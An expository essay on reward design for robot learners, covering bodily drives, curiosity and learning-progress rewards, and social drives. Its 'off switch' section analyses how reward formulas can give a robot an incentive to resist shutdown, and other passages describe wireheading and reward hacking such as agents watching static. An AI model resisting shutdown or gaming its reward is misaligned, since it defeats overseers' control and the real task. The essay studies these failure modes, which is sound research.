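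Robots can use signals from touch sensors as a substitute for pain. In *Replicating associative learning of rodents with a neuromorphic robot*, a robot drove around an arena containing bumpers marked in red, and its motion sensor registered the vibration when it hit one. After training, the robot changed course as soon as it saw red, because it had learned to associate the colour with a collision.

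A designer can also treat damage as an internal variable, with a set point of zero. If the robot infant knocked its arm while shaking the rattle, and its damage rose from 0 to 2, its drive would be √(5² + 3² + 2²) ≈ 6.16 and its reward −1.16. The robot could not gain reward overall by hurting itself and then being repaired, because the reward for the repair would at most cancel the penalty for the damage. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes a similar list of variables, including energy, strain on the motors and heat, with a weight that sets how much they count relative to the robot's task.

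The electronic skin used in the Beijing kindergarten could supply some of these readings, but somebody would have to decide how much force on each part of the robot counts as damage.

### When the reading is wrong

A bodily reward is only as accurate as the measurements it depends on, in animals as well as robots. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water if the water arrived in their mouths, but not if a tube delivered it straight to the stomach, where it would have relieved their thirst just as well. Their explanation is that digestion takes too long, so the brain uses taste and other sensations to estimate how much the drive will fall. This estimate can be wrong. For example, animals like saccharin because it tastes like something with calories, although it has none.

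A robot might also find a way to change the reading itself, which researchers call wireheading. Metoyer tested this in two simulated worlds where an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal or pick up a ball. Besides the reward for finishing, the agent had three needs that grew over time, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. In some runs, it had an action that reset all three needs to zero.

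| | Solved without the reset action | Solved with the reset action |
|---|---|---|
| First world | 71 of 80 runs | 2 of 80 runs |
| Second world | 20 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 runs |

The agents would have earned the most reward by using the reset once or twice and also solving the task. An agent's drive started at 0.75, so relief could earn it at most 0.75, and on every layout Metoyer checked, some way of solving the task earned more. The agents did not find the best plan, and their choices stayed close to random. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, they solved the first world in every run.

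Even without the reset, some agents exploited their needs by repeatedly dropping a key and picking it up again. This kept one need low but left the other two unmet, and it earned much less reward than solving the task. We can therefore use the limit on total relief to predict what an ideal learner would do, but an ordinary learner can still get stuck on a poor source of reward.

### A need or only a number

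Metoyer's agents lost reward when their needs went unmet, but nothing else happened to them, so they may not have had needs at all.

Man and Damasio think a machine must be vulnerable before it can care about what it does. People keep today's robots powered and in good repair, and small cuts do not harm a metal body. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes their alternative, a robot made of soft materials full of sensors, in which a cut through the skin threatens what is underneath. They suspect such a robot would discover its basic goals for itself and find ways to protect itself that no engineer had programmed.

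*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) sets a higher standard, that a system must really have something at stake and not just behave as though it cares. To have something at stake, it would have to produce and maintain its own parts, as living things do. A robot assembled by engineers would fail this test, however soft it was. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) similarly argues that an organism begins to decay as soon as it stops maintaining itself, while an AI model in a data centre is a pattern imposed on silicon that would stay intact without it.

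On the functional view, a drive is any regulated variable that steers learning, whatever it is made of, so a shortfall of attention could count as a need just as a shortfall of energy does. The social robot in *Context-Awareness and Biologically Inspired Behaviour Based on Attention Mechanisms* has simulated needs for feeding and entertainment, partly to get people involved in looking after it. These deficits affect what the robot asks for and what it pays attention to. If they also shaped what it learned, they would be drives in this sense.

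Solms and colleagues argue that a simulated agent that must regulate three needs under uncertainty could feel those needs. They predict that it would keep returning to a place where it had sensed signs of a satisfied need, even after those signs had become misleading. Animals similarly return to places where they received cocaine. But Solms and colleagues admit that an unfeeling machine with a faulty sensor would pass the same test, so they base their argument on the agent's inner workings instead.

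Whether a robot feels anything is a separate question from where its goals come from, and on the second question I think the evidence favours the functional view. The learning rule receives −0.83 and makes the same update whether the battery is real or simulated. The Go2's motors could overheat under either policy, but that vulnerability alone did not give the robot a goal. Only one policy had learned to keep the motors cool, because engineers had included heat in its reward and chosen 40 °C as the temperature at which the penalty would start.

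A real body adds consequences that the designer doesn't have to specify. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) defines a vulnerable body as one whose condition affects its ability to look after itself. A robot with a failing motor will have trouble reaching its charger even if its reward function has no term for motor condition. The Cyber Rodents, small robots that had to find battery packs to keep running, were vulnerable in the same way.

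### What a minus sign means

Whether a reward is negative depends on where the designer puts zero, so a reward of −0.83 would not necessarily be a small pain, even if the robot on the play mat could feel anything.

Suppose the robot's task never ends, and the designer adds 10 to every reward. Shaking the rattle now earns 9.17. At a discount of 0.9, the value of every situation rises by

10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.9² × 10 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100.

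The return from every available action also rises by 100, so the best action stays the same. A robot that never received a negative reward could therefore have the same best policy as one that received almost only negative rewards. Whether a reward acts as a punishment depends on whether the action leads to less than the robot could otherwise expect, not on the reward's sign alone. The advantage that COACH uses, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures this difference, and it does not change here because both terms rise by 100.

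*Qualia Optimization* (Thomas, 2025), a set of slides, applies a similar argument to felt experience. If AI systems have experiences, and more reward means better ones, a designer could add a constant to each reward and subtract it wherever the learning algorithm uses the reward. The system would compute the same things and behave the same way, but its supposed wellbeing might go from 7 to 700. Even without the added constant, the numbers are arbitrary, because the same eight bits can represent 164, −36 or 37, depending on the convention for reading them.

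Thomas also considers prediction error, the bracketed term in the temporal-difference formula, because dopamine seems to signal something like it in the brain. But changing the units of reward changes this error too. A measure of how strongly the system reinforces its own behaviour works better, since changing the units does not affect how much more likely an action has become. However, Thomas has no general definition of reinforcement and ends without a satisfactory formula. These arguments show that we cannot find out whether robots feel anything by looking at the size or sign of their rewards, but they do not rule out that robots have feelings.

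### The off switch

Thomas's constant does not affect behaviour because the algorithm later removes it. If the constant stays in, it can change the best policy in any task that can end.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step until it docks with its charger, which ends the task. At a discount of 0.9, docking in two steps is worth −1.9 and docking in five is worth −4.1, so the robot should dock as quickly as possible. Now add 10 to every reward, so that each step earns 9. Docking in two steps is worth 17.1, docking in five is worth 36.9, and never docking is worth 90, so the robot should now avoid the charger. Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference to the best behavior in an endless task, but it does here because the robot receives the constant more times the longer it takes to dock.

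Rewarding a robot for keeping its energy up can give it a reason either to avoid being switched off for good or to switch itself off, depending on the reward formula. The first possibility is a common objection to bodily reward. Suppose a robot infant's reward at each step is 10 minus its energy shortfall. At a steady shortfall of 4, it receives 6 per step while on and 0 when off. Once it has learned what the switch does, its best policy may be to keep away from anyone who might press it. If the designer leaves out the 10, the robot receives −4 per step while on, so it has a reason to press the switch itself.

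If the reward is the fall in drive, a robot whose drive stays the same earns 0, just as it would if it were off. A hungry robot beside its charger could lose reward by being switched off, but never more than its current drive. A fully satisfied robot has nothing to gain from staying on, because its drive can only rise. This assumes that switching off does not count as a rise in drive. If the designer scores it like a dead battery, the robot again has a reason to resist being switched off.

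Metoyer notes that other researchers have recommended bounded rewards as safer because they reduce the incentive for extreme actions. A fully charged robot gains nothing by seizing a second charger, except insurance against losing the first. However, Metoyer's own experiments show that limiting the reward does not guarantee that the robot will learn the policy its designer intended.

Some advocates of vulnerable machines want the robot to avoid its own end. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, propose agents that can end permanently, with no reset. Such an agent would try to keep its empowerment high, meaning its influence over what happens later. A robot switched off permanently has no influence, so this design gives it a strong reason to resist shutdown. They expect the same motive to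 lead to care for others, because other agents can widen or narrow its future options.

Man and Damasio also suggest that a self-protecting robot would not be dangerous if it had empathy, so that other people's feelings affected its own. Yoshida and Man tested a version of this idea in a simulation with two agents. One could fetch food, while its partner was trapped at the other end of a short track without any. A run ended when either agent's energy left the safe range. When the first agent could observe its partner's condition but had only its own needs, it did not share, and the pair lasted about 350 steps. When half of the partner's drive was added to its own instead, they lasted 2,147 steps on average. With both the added drive and a view of the partner's condition, they lasted over 2,600.

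In another simulation, both agents could move around and find food, but either could have an accident and be unable to move until the other fed it. Each therefore depended on the other, as Christov-Moore and colleagues envisage. Agents rewarded only for meeting their own needs still did not learn to help. This is evidence against the idea that shared vulnerability is enough to produce care. However, the reward may be partly responsible, because an agent rewarded when its drive falls loses little when a run ends.

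Yoshida and Man had to build concern for the partner into the reward, and they chose its weight. Even with such concern, a robot that shared only its caregiver's hunger and cold might have no added reason to let the caregiver turn it off, because a caregiver who wants to do so may be neither hungry nor cold.

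## Reward from curiosity and learning progress

Young infants grasp, throw, bite, squash and shout at new objects even when they are fed, warm and unhurt. Reward for reducing drives such as hunger does not explain this, because a learner whose drives are satisfied has no more of that reward to gain. If learning is itself rewarding, a robot infant has a reason to explore even without an unmet need or anyone to please.

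Psychologists first tried to fit exploration into Hull's theory by adding a drive to explore and another to manipulate objects. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan describe Robert White's 1959 objection that exploration, unlike hunger, is not a response to a disturbance in the body. They build instead on Daniel Berlyne's observation that the most rewarding situations lie between the familiar and the completely strange.

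A robot that learns throughout its life should eventually be able to do thousands of things. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) point out in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that without a reward from curiosity or learning progress, engineers would have to write a reward function for each of them, along with easier versions to practise on. Infants learn without such a planned set of tasks. They often ignore the toy an adult has picked out and play with a bunch of keys instead.

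Barto places intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on a continuum, but Oudeyer and Kaplan call a robot's reward intrinsic only if its formula ignores what the sensor readings mean. To reward a robot for its energy level, a designer has to know which reading comes from the battery. A reward for surprise works the same way on any reading, so a designer could use the same formula in a robot dog or a robot arm. For the same reason, the formula doesn't distinguish dangerous objects, such as kitchen knives, from safe ones, such as rattles.

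### Four signals

Novelty is the simplest signal. The robot counts its visits to each situation, and the reward shrinks as the count grows, for example as

r = 1 ÷ N(s)

where N(s) is the number of times the robot has been in situation s. The first visit earns 1 and the tenth earns 0.1. A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so every count would stay at 1. Researchers therefore use a statistical model to estimate how familiar an image is, which they call a pseudo-count.

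A robot can also earn reward for being wrong. It predicts what it will sense next, ŝ, and compares this with what it then senses, s′:

r = |s′ − ŝ|

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this reward in 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). The playroom agent that mastered the light switch and the toy monkey used this type of reward, since it earned more for changes it had predicted to be unlikely.

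In the same year, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the fall in error instead of the error itself. Learning progress is

r = (error before learning from the event) − (error after).

Schmidhuber later generalised this idea in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). When a learner discovers a regularity, it can describe its experience more briefly, and its reward is how much shorter the description becomes.

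Empowerment depends on what the robot could do next, whatever it has learned so far. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it as the most information an agent could send from its actuators to its sensors by way of the world. For a single step,

E(s) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

Here A is the robot's action in situation s, S′ is what it senses next, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when many different things could happen, and the second is small when the robot's action determines which of them happens. The maximum is over all the probabilities the robot could assign to its actions.

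A robot that can move in four directions can reach four different places from the middle of an open floor, so its empowerment there is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so there are only three possible results and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In a box too tight to move in, its empowerment is 0 bits.

Klyubin and colleagues argue that many of the things living creatures pursue increase their empowerment. Sugar gives a bacterium time to move to better places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. They suggest that empowerment could guide an animal where evolution has not yet produced a more specific drive, and that such a drive might later develop from it. Engineers can use the formula for empowerment whether or not they accept this hypothesis about animals.

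After one shake of the rattle, the robot's error in predicting the sound falls from 0.50 to 0.40. An error-seeking robot receives a reward of 0.50 for this shake and will receive 0.40 for the next. A progress-seeking robot receives the drop in error, 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. The novelty reward depends on how often the robot has shaken the rattle before, and would be 1/3 on the third shake. Empowerment depends on what else the robot could have done with the rattle, and is 2 bits if the robot can reliably make four different sounds.

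None of these figures includes the unit of energy that the robot used up, and none depends on whether a caregiver was watching.

### A screen full of static

Suppose someone leaves a screen of random static beside the mat. The robot cannot learn to predict it, so its error stays at 0.90, and an error-seeking robot earns 0.90 for every step it spends watching. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from watching forever is 0.90 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9. If each shake of the rattle removes a fifth of the remaining error, the rattle's return is only about 1.8, so the robot should abandon the rattle and watch the static.

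A progress-seeking robot gets a reward of 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 from the screen, so it goes back to the rattle. It won't stay there forever either, because its rewards shrink from 0.10 to 0.08, 0.064 and so on. Their total can never exceed 0.50, the error the robot started with, just as the total reward for a fall in drive is limited.

The screen has been a standard example for decades. In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004) imagined an error-seeking robot that would "stare fascinated" at a television with no programme on it. Their 2007 paper gave the more worrying example of a robot that keeps running fast into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce.

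The trap later appeared in deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games. One network turned each screen image into a short list of features, and another predicted the features that would follow the agent's action. The reward was the squared error of this prediction. The agents received no reward for playing well and no signal that a game had ended.

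Curious agents often played well anyway. In 75% of the Atari games, the better of two versions of the agent scored more than one that pressed buttons at random. A curious agent got through 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros*. In Breakout, a game about knocking down bricks with a ball, the pattern of remaining bricks became harder to predict the longer the agent survived. Dying sent it back to the familiar start, where there was little curiosity reward, so it learned to avoid dying. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the game's software.

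Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity worked in these games because designers arrange them to keep showing players something new, so curiosity and the score reward much the same behaviour. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the two rewarded different behaviour, and a curious agent could do worse than a random one. An ordinary room is not arranged to lead a robot to useful discoveries.

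The static problem did not arise in the games, so Burda and colleagues built a test for it. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the far room of a nine-room maze. It never reached that room without a curiosity reward, but with one it typically learned to get there every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

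*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies watching the television as reward hacking. The designer uses prediction error to estimate how much the robot can learn from a situation, but the television produces prediction error without teaching the robot anything. A reward for novelty can also fail. If the television shuffled a few preset pictures, they would soon become familiar and the reward would fade, but an endless supply of new pictures could keep the robot watching forever.

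### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Rewarding learning progress steers a robot away from the static only if the robot measures progress properly. The obvious method compares the robot's recent error with its error a moment earlier, whatever it was doing at the time. Oudeyer and colleagues noticed that a robot using this method could get reward without learning anything by shutting its eyes in front of the static. Darkness is easy to predict, so its error would drop from 0.90 to 0, giving it a reward of 0.90. The rattle gives a reward of only 0.10, so the robot would open and shut its eyes over and over instead.

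Their solution, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares similar experiences with each other. The robot stores each experience as a set of numbers: its sensor readings, the action it took and what it sensed next. At first, all experiences belong to one region. When a region holds more than a set number of experiences (50 in the 2004 version), the program divides it in two. It chooses one sensor reading or action setting, and a value at which to divide it, so that outcomes within each group are as similar as possible. For example, if loud sounds make a toy jump and soft ones do not, the program will tend to divide loud from soft. It keeps dividing regions as the robot gains experience.

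Each region has its own predictor, which can be very simple. In these experiments, it found the most similar past experience in the region and predicted the same outcome. Each region also keeps a list of its own past errors. The learning progress of a region is

LP = (average error some time ago) − (average error now)

where both averages cover a couple of dozen predictions or so, in order to smooth out chance. "Some time ago" counts only visits to that region. When the robot shuts its eyes, the program compares its error with the last time its eyes were shut, and finds no progress.

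To choose an action, the robot finds the region each available action would fall into and picks the action whose region has the highest learning progress. On the play mat, the comparison might look like this.

| Region | Average error some time ago | Average error now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking the rattle | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Watching the static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Looking at a blank wall | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

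The robot shakes the rattle until its error there stops falling, and then another region has the highest learning progress. Some of the time, typically 35% in the 2007 version, it acts at random instead. Otherwise, it might never return to a region that seemed unlearnable at first but has since become learnable.

Oudeyer and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot with two wheels and a toy that responded to sound. When the robot made sounds in one range of frequencies, the toy moved at random. In a second range, the toy jumped to the robot, so the distance between them was always close to zero. In a third, the toy stood still, and the distance depended on how the robot drove. The robot tried everything for about 250 steps, concentrated on making the toy jump, and then moved on to the range where the toy stood still. It largely avoided the sounds that made the toy move at random.

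Over 100 runs, the curious robot learned to predict the harder, learnable part about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random, and its final error was slightly lower. The random robot was ahead at first because the curious robot was still working on the easy part. A version that sought out prediction errors spent its time on uninteresting situations.

### The Playground Experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues ran the next test on a physical robot, a Sony AIBO robot dog. They put it on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot could not walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite in the direction it was facing. Five numbers controlled these movements: two for the head's direction, two for the strength and angle of the bash, and one for the depth of the crouch.

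The robot had three binary sensors, which detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. It had to learn to predict their readings from its actions. At the start, it had no information about which movements affected which sensors, or that biting works only on something within reach of the mouth. Random actions would hardly ever have produced a bite or a swing.

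Oudeyer and colleagues recorded which movements the robot made, what it faced and how often it succeeded. In the run they described in 2004, they distinguished five phases:

1. The robot moved at random.
2. It stopped biting and bashing and mostly looked around, learning that most directions contained no object.
3. It bit and bashed a great deal, but usually not towards the toys.
4. It turned towards the toys, without yet matching the movement to the toy.
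5. It had periods of biting the toy it could bite and bashing the one it could bash, up to 30 times as often as random action would have produced.

Nobody had programmed the robot to bite or bash anything. No two runs were identical, and Oudeyer and colleagues compare this variation to differences among infants, some of whom crawl before they can sit.

A run took many hours, so the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a simulation on the record and ran the experiment 200 times in it. In every run, the simulated robot reached a period when it often bit objects successfully, and in 78% it reached one when it often bashed them successfully. The complete sequence, in which the robot first concentrated on looking and then progressed from aimless to well-aimed movements for both biting and bashing, occurred in 34% of runs. These percentages come from a model of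 one robot on one mat, so they cannot show how often a physical robot would develop in this order somewhere else.

The order also depends partly on the body that the designers chose. Looking takes two numbers, biting takes three (including the direction of the head) and bashing takes four. The robot usually learned them in that order, as we would expect if movements with fewer numbers are easier to learn. Oudeyer and colleagues correctly describe this as growing complexity, but they had set the levels of complexity themselves by deciding how many numbers each movement should have.

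Oudeyer and colleagues also simplified the robot's world. The toys carried black-and-white tags that the camera could easily recognise. Each toy came to rest before the robot moved again, so the robot's actions had no lasting consequences. The robot considered only the next reward, so it would not have crossed a dull stretch of floor to reach something interesting beyond it. The researchers call their system a tool for thinking about infants rather than a model of them, and they do not believe that learning progress is a child's only motive.

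Even so, the experiment is good evidence that one reward formula with no term for biting or bashing can lead a physical robot to learn both, and to move from easy activities to harder ones without a teacher telling it when.

### Goals that learners set for themselves

A robot can learn to predict how a toy will behave very well without being able to do much with it. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) therefore separates rewards for better prediction from rewards for control. In the second group, the learner earns its reward by achieving goals it sets itself. The paper calls such learners autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal".

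Their definition of a goal has two parts:

g = (z, R)

z is a compact description of the goal, such as a picture, a position or a sentence, and R is a function that scores how far the learner has achieved it. For the robot on the mat, z might be "the rattle is in the left hand", and R might give 1 if the touch sensors in that hand report the rattle and 0 if they do not.

At the start of each attempt, the robot samples a goal. It then acts using a policy that takes both the goal and the situation as inputs, so the same network can reach for the rattle on one attempt and push it away on the next. R scores the result, and the policy learns from this score as its reward.

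A robot can learn from a failed attempt. If it tries to lift a rattle and knocks it off the mat, it has failed at lifting but has found a way to get the rattle onto the floor. Hindsight training, a common technique, stores the attempt as a success at that other goal.

The robot also needs a rule for choosing goals. It could, for instance, measure learning progress by its success rate and practise the goal whose rate is rising fastest. Suppose it touches the rattle on nine attempts out of ten, just as it did last week, and has never stood up. If its success at lifting the rattle has risen from two in ten to five in ten, it should practise lifting. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, describe the result as a curriculum that the learner makes for itself, from easy goals to hard ones, until it has mastered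 everything it can achieve. They consider the way the learner represents its goals crucial, since it cannot choose a goal it has no way to describe.

Language models greatly widen the range of possible descriptions, because an agent built on one can write its goals in words. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) acknowledges that such an agent is still limited by its implementation and by its designers' instructions, even when those instructions are as vague as a request to maximise its long-term creative impact.

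An autotelic robot chooses which goals to attempt, which a robot with a fixed reward cannot do, but its designers determine which goals it can describe, how it scores them and what makes one worth choosing. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) argues that, with both curiosity and self-set goals, an engineered signal still defines what counts as progress. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) grants that these methods fix the standards of success less rigidly in advance, but finds that no machine yet has standards that arise from its own organisation.

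The objection is correct, but it also applies to children, who don't choose their sense of touch or decide to find half-familiar things interesting. The practical difficulty seems to me more serious, because a robot rewarded for learning progress gets as much reward for learning how a caregiver's glasses break as for learning how a rattle sounds. *From Language to Drives* (2026) describes the problem of aligning this kind of open-ended learning with what people want as largely unresolved.

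### How each signal fails

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) sets out a research agenda for comparing these signals and studying what an agent would do if it maximised each one.

Rewarding a robot for prediction error or novelty leads it to stare at noise. Belikov suggests an easy workaround: train a network to guess the robot's action from the images before and after it. Its features should contain only what the robot can control, so the robot can ignore static that changes by itself. However, the television in Burda and colleagues' maze slowed down two types of agent, and one of them already used such features. The agent had the remote control, so a change of picture was the best clue that it had pressed the button, and the features had to include the screen.

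Novelty scores can also be misleading when the program rates each attempt against the latest batch. If all the attempts become more alike, the program magnifies the small differences that remain, so the most unusual attempt still gets a high score even though the robot is exploring less and less.

Learning progress avoids rewarding noise, but it can run out. Belikov warns that a learner can exhaust any fixed intrinsic reward or find a way to exploit it. For example, a robot could exploit information gain, a related reward based on how much an observation reduces the robot's uncertainty about the state of the world. Each throw of a fair die resolves log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits of uncertainty about which face is up, so the robot could throw a die forever and earn the full reward each time. Learning progress would give it no reward once it had learned that all six faces are equally likely.

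A robot that maximises empowerment ignores static because it has no control over it, but it gets stuck on things it can control. A switch with 64 settings is worth 6 bits, three times as much as a rattle with four sounds. Belikov compares this to people who cannot stop playing computer games, because a game offers many different results and responds reliably. The robot could also get reward by scribbling random symbols in a notebook, since it can read them back later. Two robots could both get the maximum reward by exchanging random messages and predictable replies, without saying anything useful.

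Empowerment over a single step also misses effects that depend on several actions. Suppose a lamp lights only if the robot's last two button presses were different. If the robot does not remember the first press, neither press alone gives it any information about the lamp, so one-step empowerment is 0. Yet the two presses together determine the lamp completely, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit. Designers can measure empowerment over several steps instead, but this takes much more computation. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* gives this general form, in which a whole sequence of actions takes the place of A. With continuous movements, the robot may also inflate its score by making its movements larger and larger, so the designer has to cap them.

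### Combining the signals

These signals fail in different ways, so one may be able to compensate for another's weakness. Belikov describes a robot that learns a set of distinct skills and earns reward when an observer could tell from its position which skill it is using. It could earn this reward by standing near the middle of a room and leaning in a slightly different direction for each skill. Adding a novelty reward for getting far from places it has already been would push it out into the room. Similarly, information gain can be added to prediction error. In front of static, prediction error is high but information gain is low because the robot learns little about the world, whereas in an unexplored corridor both are high.

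Belikov does not think better formulas will be enough, because probably nothing on the agent's side can keep it from getting stuck on a toy. In Belikov's view, people and animals stop because they get hungry. Belikov therefore proposes giving the agent a limited store of energy that every action draws on. As the store runs down, the agent's movements become weaker and less accurate. Food restores the energy but brings no reward.

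A low battery can greatly reduce a robot's empowerment. Suppose the robot can reliably produce four results with its rattle, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. If its battery then runs low and half of its movements become random, its empowerment drops to about 0.45 bits. The robot therefore has a reason to recharge, even though its reward formula has no term for energy. Yoshida and Man call this a vulnerable body.

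The alternative is a weighted sum of curiosity and bodily need, which Oudeyer and colleagues also allow for. Shaking the rattle earned 0.10 for learning progress and −0.83 for the change in drive, so learning would need a weight of more than 8.3 for the shake to be worth it. The designer has to pick that weight, and a robot with a high one might play until its battery died. In Belikov's design, the trade-off depends on how quickly the robot's movements deteriorate. The designer has to pick that rate too in a simulation, but in a physical robot it partly depends on the hardware.

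Other agents could help too, by disturbing a toy or competing for it. But two robots might each settle on a toy and leave the other alone.

Belikov also proposes an agent that learns in two stages. At first it moves without any goal, and its reward mixes learning progress, prediction error and diversity. After that, a slower, higher-level part of the agent sets targets, and the lower-level part earns reward for getting closer to them:

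r = (distance to the target before) − (distance after)

The higher level learns which targets are reachable and informative. An infant similarly waves its arms for months before it starts reaching for things, but for the robot, the designer decides when the first stage ends.

All of this is still a plan. The main test would put predators and prey in a simulated world, with a controllable toy and a noisy television as distractions. Belikov would measure how much time the agents waste on the toy and how low their energy falls before they look for food.

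## Built-in drives for attention, comfort and approval

Designers could also build a robot infant to need other people. Company, comfort or approval would then be a primary reward, so a caregiver's smile would reward the robot directly, as charging does, even if smiles never led to charging.

The robot may not need a built-in social drive, however. A baby that gets milk from its mother several times a day could come to value her just as the robot came to value the sight of its charger. If that were the whole explanation for the baby's attachment, engineers could leave out the social drive and let the robot learn to value whoever charges it.

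### Comfort without food

The psychologist Harry Harlow tested the milk explanation on infant rhesus monkeys and reported the results in *The Nature of Love* (1958). He took eight monkeys from their mothers soon after birth and gave each two artificial mothers. One was a bare wire frame, and the other a block of wood covered with sponge rubber and towelling. Four monkeys could get milk only from the wire mother, and the other four only from the cloth one.

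Both groups drank about the same amount and gained weight at the same rate. Both also spent most of the day clinging to the cloth mother and very little time on the wire one. If the monkeys had learned to value a mother because of her milk, the four that fed from the wire mother should have become attached to it. When Harlow frightened the monkeys with a moving toy bear, they ran to the cloth mother and held on. Once they had calmed down, some went over to look at the bear.

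This is strong evidence that comfort is a reward in its own right, at least for monkeys. But the cloth mother never did anything, so the experiment tested the effect of softness, not of company. A designer could reproduce this part of the drive with a touch sensor and a blanket. In *Attachments and Goals*, Minsky (2005) mentions Harlow's finding alongside the work of psychiatrist John Bowlby, who noticed that infants can become attached to children of their own age who have never fed or looked after them. Bowlby concluded that how quickly and intensely a person responds to a child usually matters more for attachment than physical care does.

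### Smiles that follow a sound

Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West (2003) tested how quick responses affect babbling. Science News' *Babble Rousers* describes the experiment, in which 30 infants, about eight months old, played with their mothers for three ten-minute periods. In the first and third periods, the mothers played as they liked. In the second, whenever the baby made a sound, half the mothers immediately smiled, moved closer and touched the baby, without speaking. The other mothers did the same things when the researchers prompted them through headphones, usually when the baby had not just made a sound.

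The babies who received well-timed responses began almost immediately to produce more syllables such as "da" and "gu". They also breathed more deeply as they vocalised, which made their sounds clearer and less nasal. They were still ahead of the other group in the third period, although all the babies vocalised less by then. Goldstein told KSL that a parent's response signals to the baby that a sound was successful.

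The babies in both groups got smiles and touches, so friendlier mothers are unlikely to explain the difference. The mothers also kept quiet, so the babies had no new speech to imitate. The groups differed in whether a smile came straight after a sound, and this kind of timing makes a reward signal useful to a learner. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* therefore treats the experiment as a test of social reinforcement. It compares the babies with young male cowbirds, whose songs develop partly in response to a small wing movement that females make after songs they prefer. The psychologist Michael Owren told Science News that the two cases may work differently, since only male cowbirds learn these songs and only females teach them.

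In a follow-up study, *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), mothers spoke to their nine-and-a-half-month-old babies instead. The babies rapidly restructured their babbling when the speech came right after their own sounds.

These experiments show that a timely response rewards a baby, but the reward might come as much from making something happen as from the mother. Keren-Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues (2021), in *Did I just do that?*, replaced the mother's response with a colourful moving shape that appeared on a tablet whenever the baby vocalised. Thirty babies, about six and a half months old, had five minutes with the tablet. Another 30 watched recordings of the shapes the first group had produced, so their own sounds had no effect. In the first group, 83% of the babies vocalised more in the second half of the session than in the first,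 compared with 47% of those who watched recordings.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the two groups did not differ in how much they vocalised overall, and the researchers decided to compare the two halves only after looking at some of the data. Still, it is a reason to doubt that babies need a social drive to find responses rewarding. A reward for control, such as empowerment, could produce the same behaviour.

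Goldstein's group has since compared a person with a toy car. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the car or the person responded to some babies' sounds for ten minutes, while other babies got responses at times unrelated to what they did. When the responses then stopped for two minutes, babies in every group became more vocal, especially those whose car had responded to their sounds. They grabbed the car, moved it around and babbled at it, while babies in other groups looked more to their caregivers. Babies seem to learn to expect such responses. Newswise's *Babies learn power of voice through experimentation* describes an earlier study in which five-month-olds babbled in a burst when responses stopped, but two-month-olds did not.

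There is good evidence that comfort is a primary reward, but the evidence for attention is less clear. This might not matter to an engineer, because a robot rewarded when something responded to it promptly would seek out people anyway. Few things in an ordinary room respond as often as a person does. A toy car that responded to every sound would be an exception, and the robot might prefer it to its caregiver.

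### Robots with social drives

Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet at MIT in the late 1990s. The robot was a mechanical head with large eyes and movable ears and lips. Its three drives were for contact with people, stimulation from things such as toys, and rest.

Each drive had a target range. When nobody was around, the social drive drifted out of this range in one direction, and Kismet looked for a face. When someone came too close or moved too much, the drive went out of range in the other direction, and Kismet turned away. The stimulation drive worked similarly with toys. When the need for rest grew strong enough, Kismet closed its eyes and "slept" while its drives returned to normal. Its face showed the state of its drives, so people could tell whether to interact with it more or less.

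The homeostatic drive formula measures distance from a set point in either direction, so it can represent too much company as well as too little. But Kismet's drives selected among behaviours its designers had already built, much as a low battery changed the steering of Grey Walter's tortoises. The robot did not use them as a reward for learning new behaviour. Kismet shows that engineers can build a regulated need for company, but it does not show what a robot would learn from one.

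Lola Cañamero and Antoine Hiolle worked on a robot whose social needs affect how it explores. They let an AIBO, the same kind of robot dog used in the Playground Experiment, explore unfamiliar objects. Its arousal, a number representing stress, rose when it met things it had not yet learned about. If its arousal rose too high, the robot looked for its caregiver and called for help. A pat or the sight of a face lowered its arousal, and the robot could go back to exploring.

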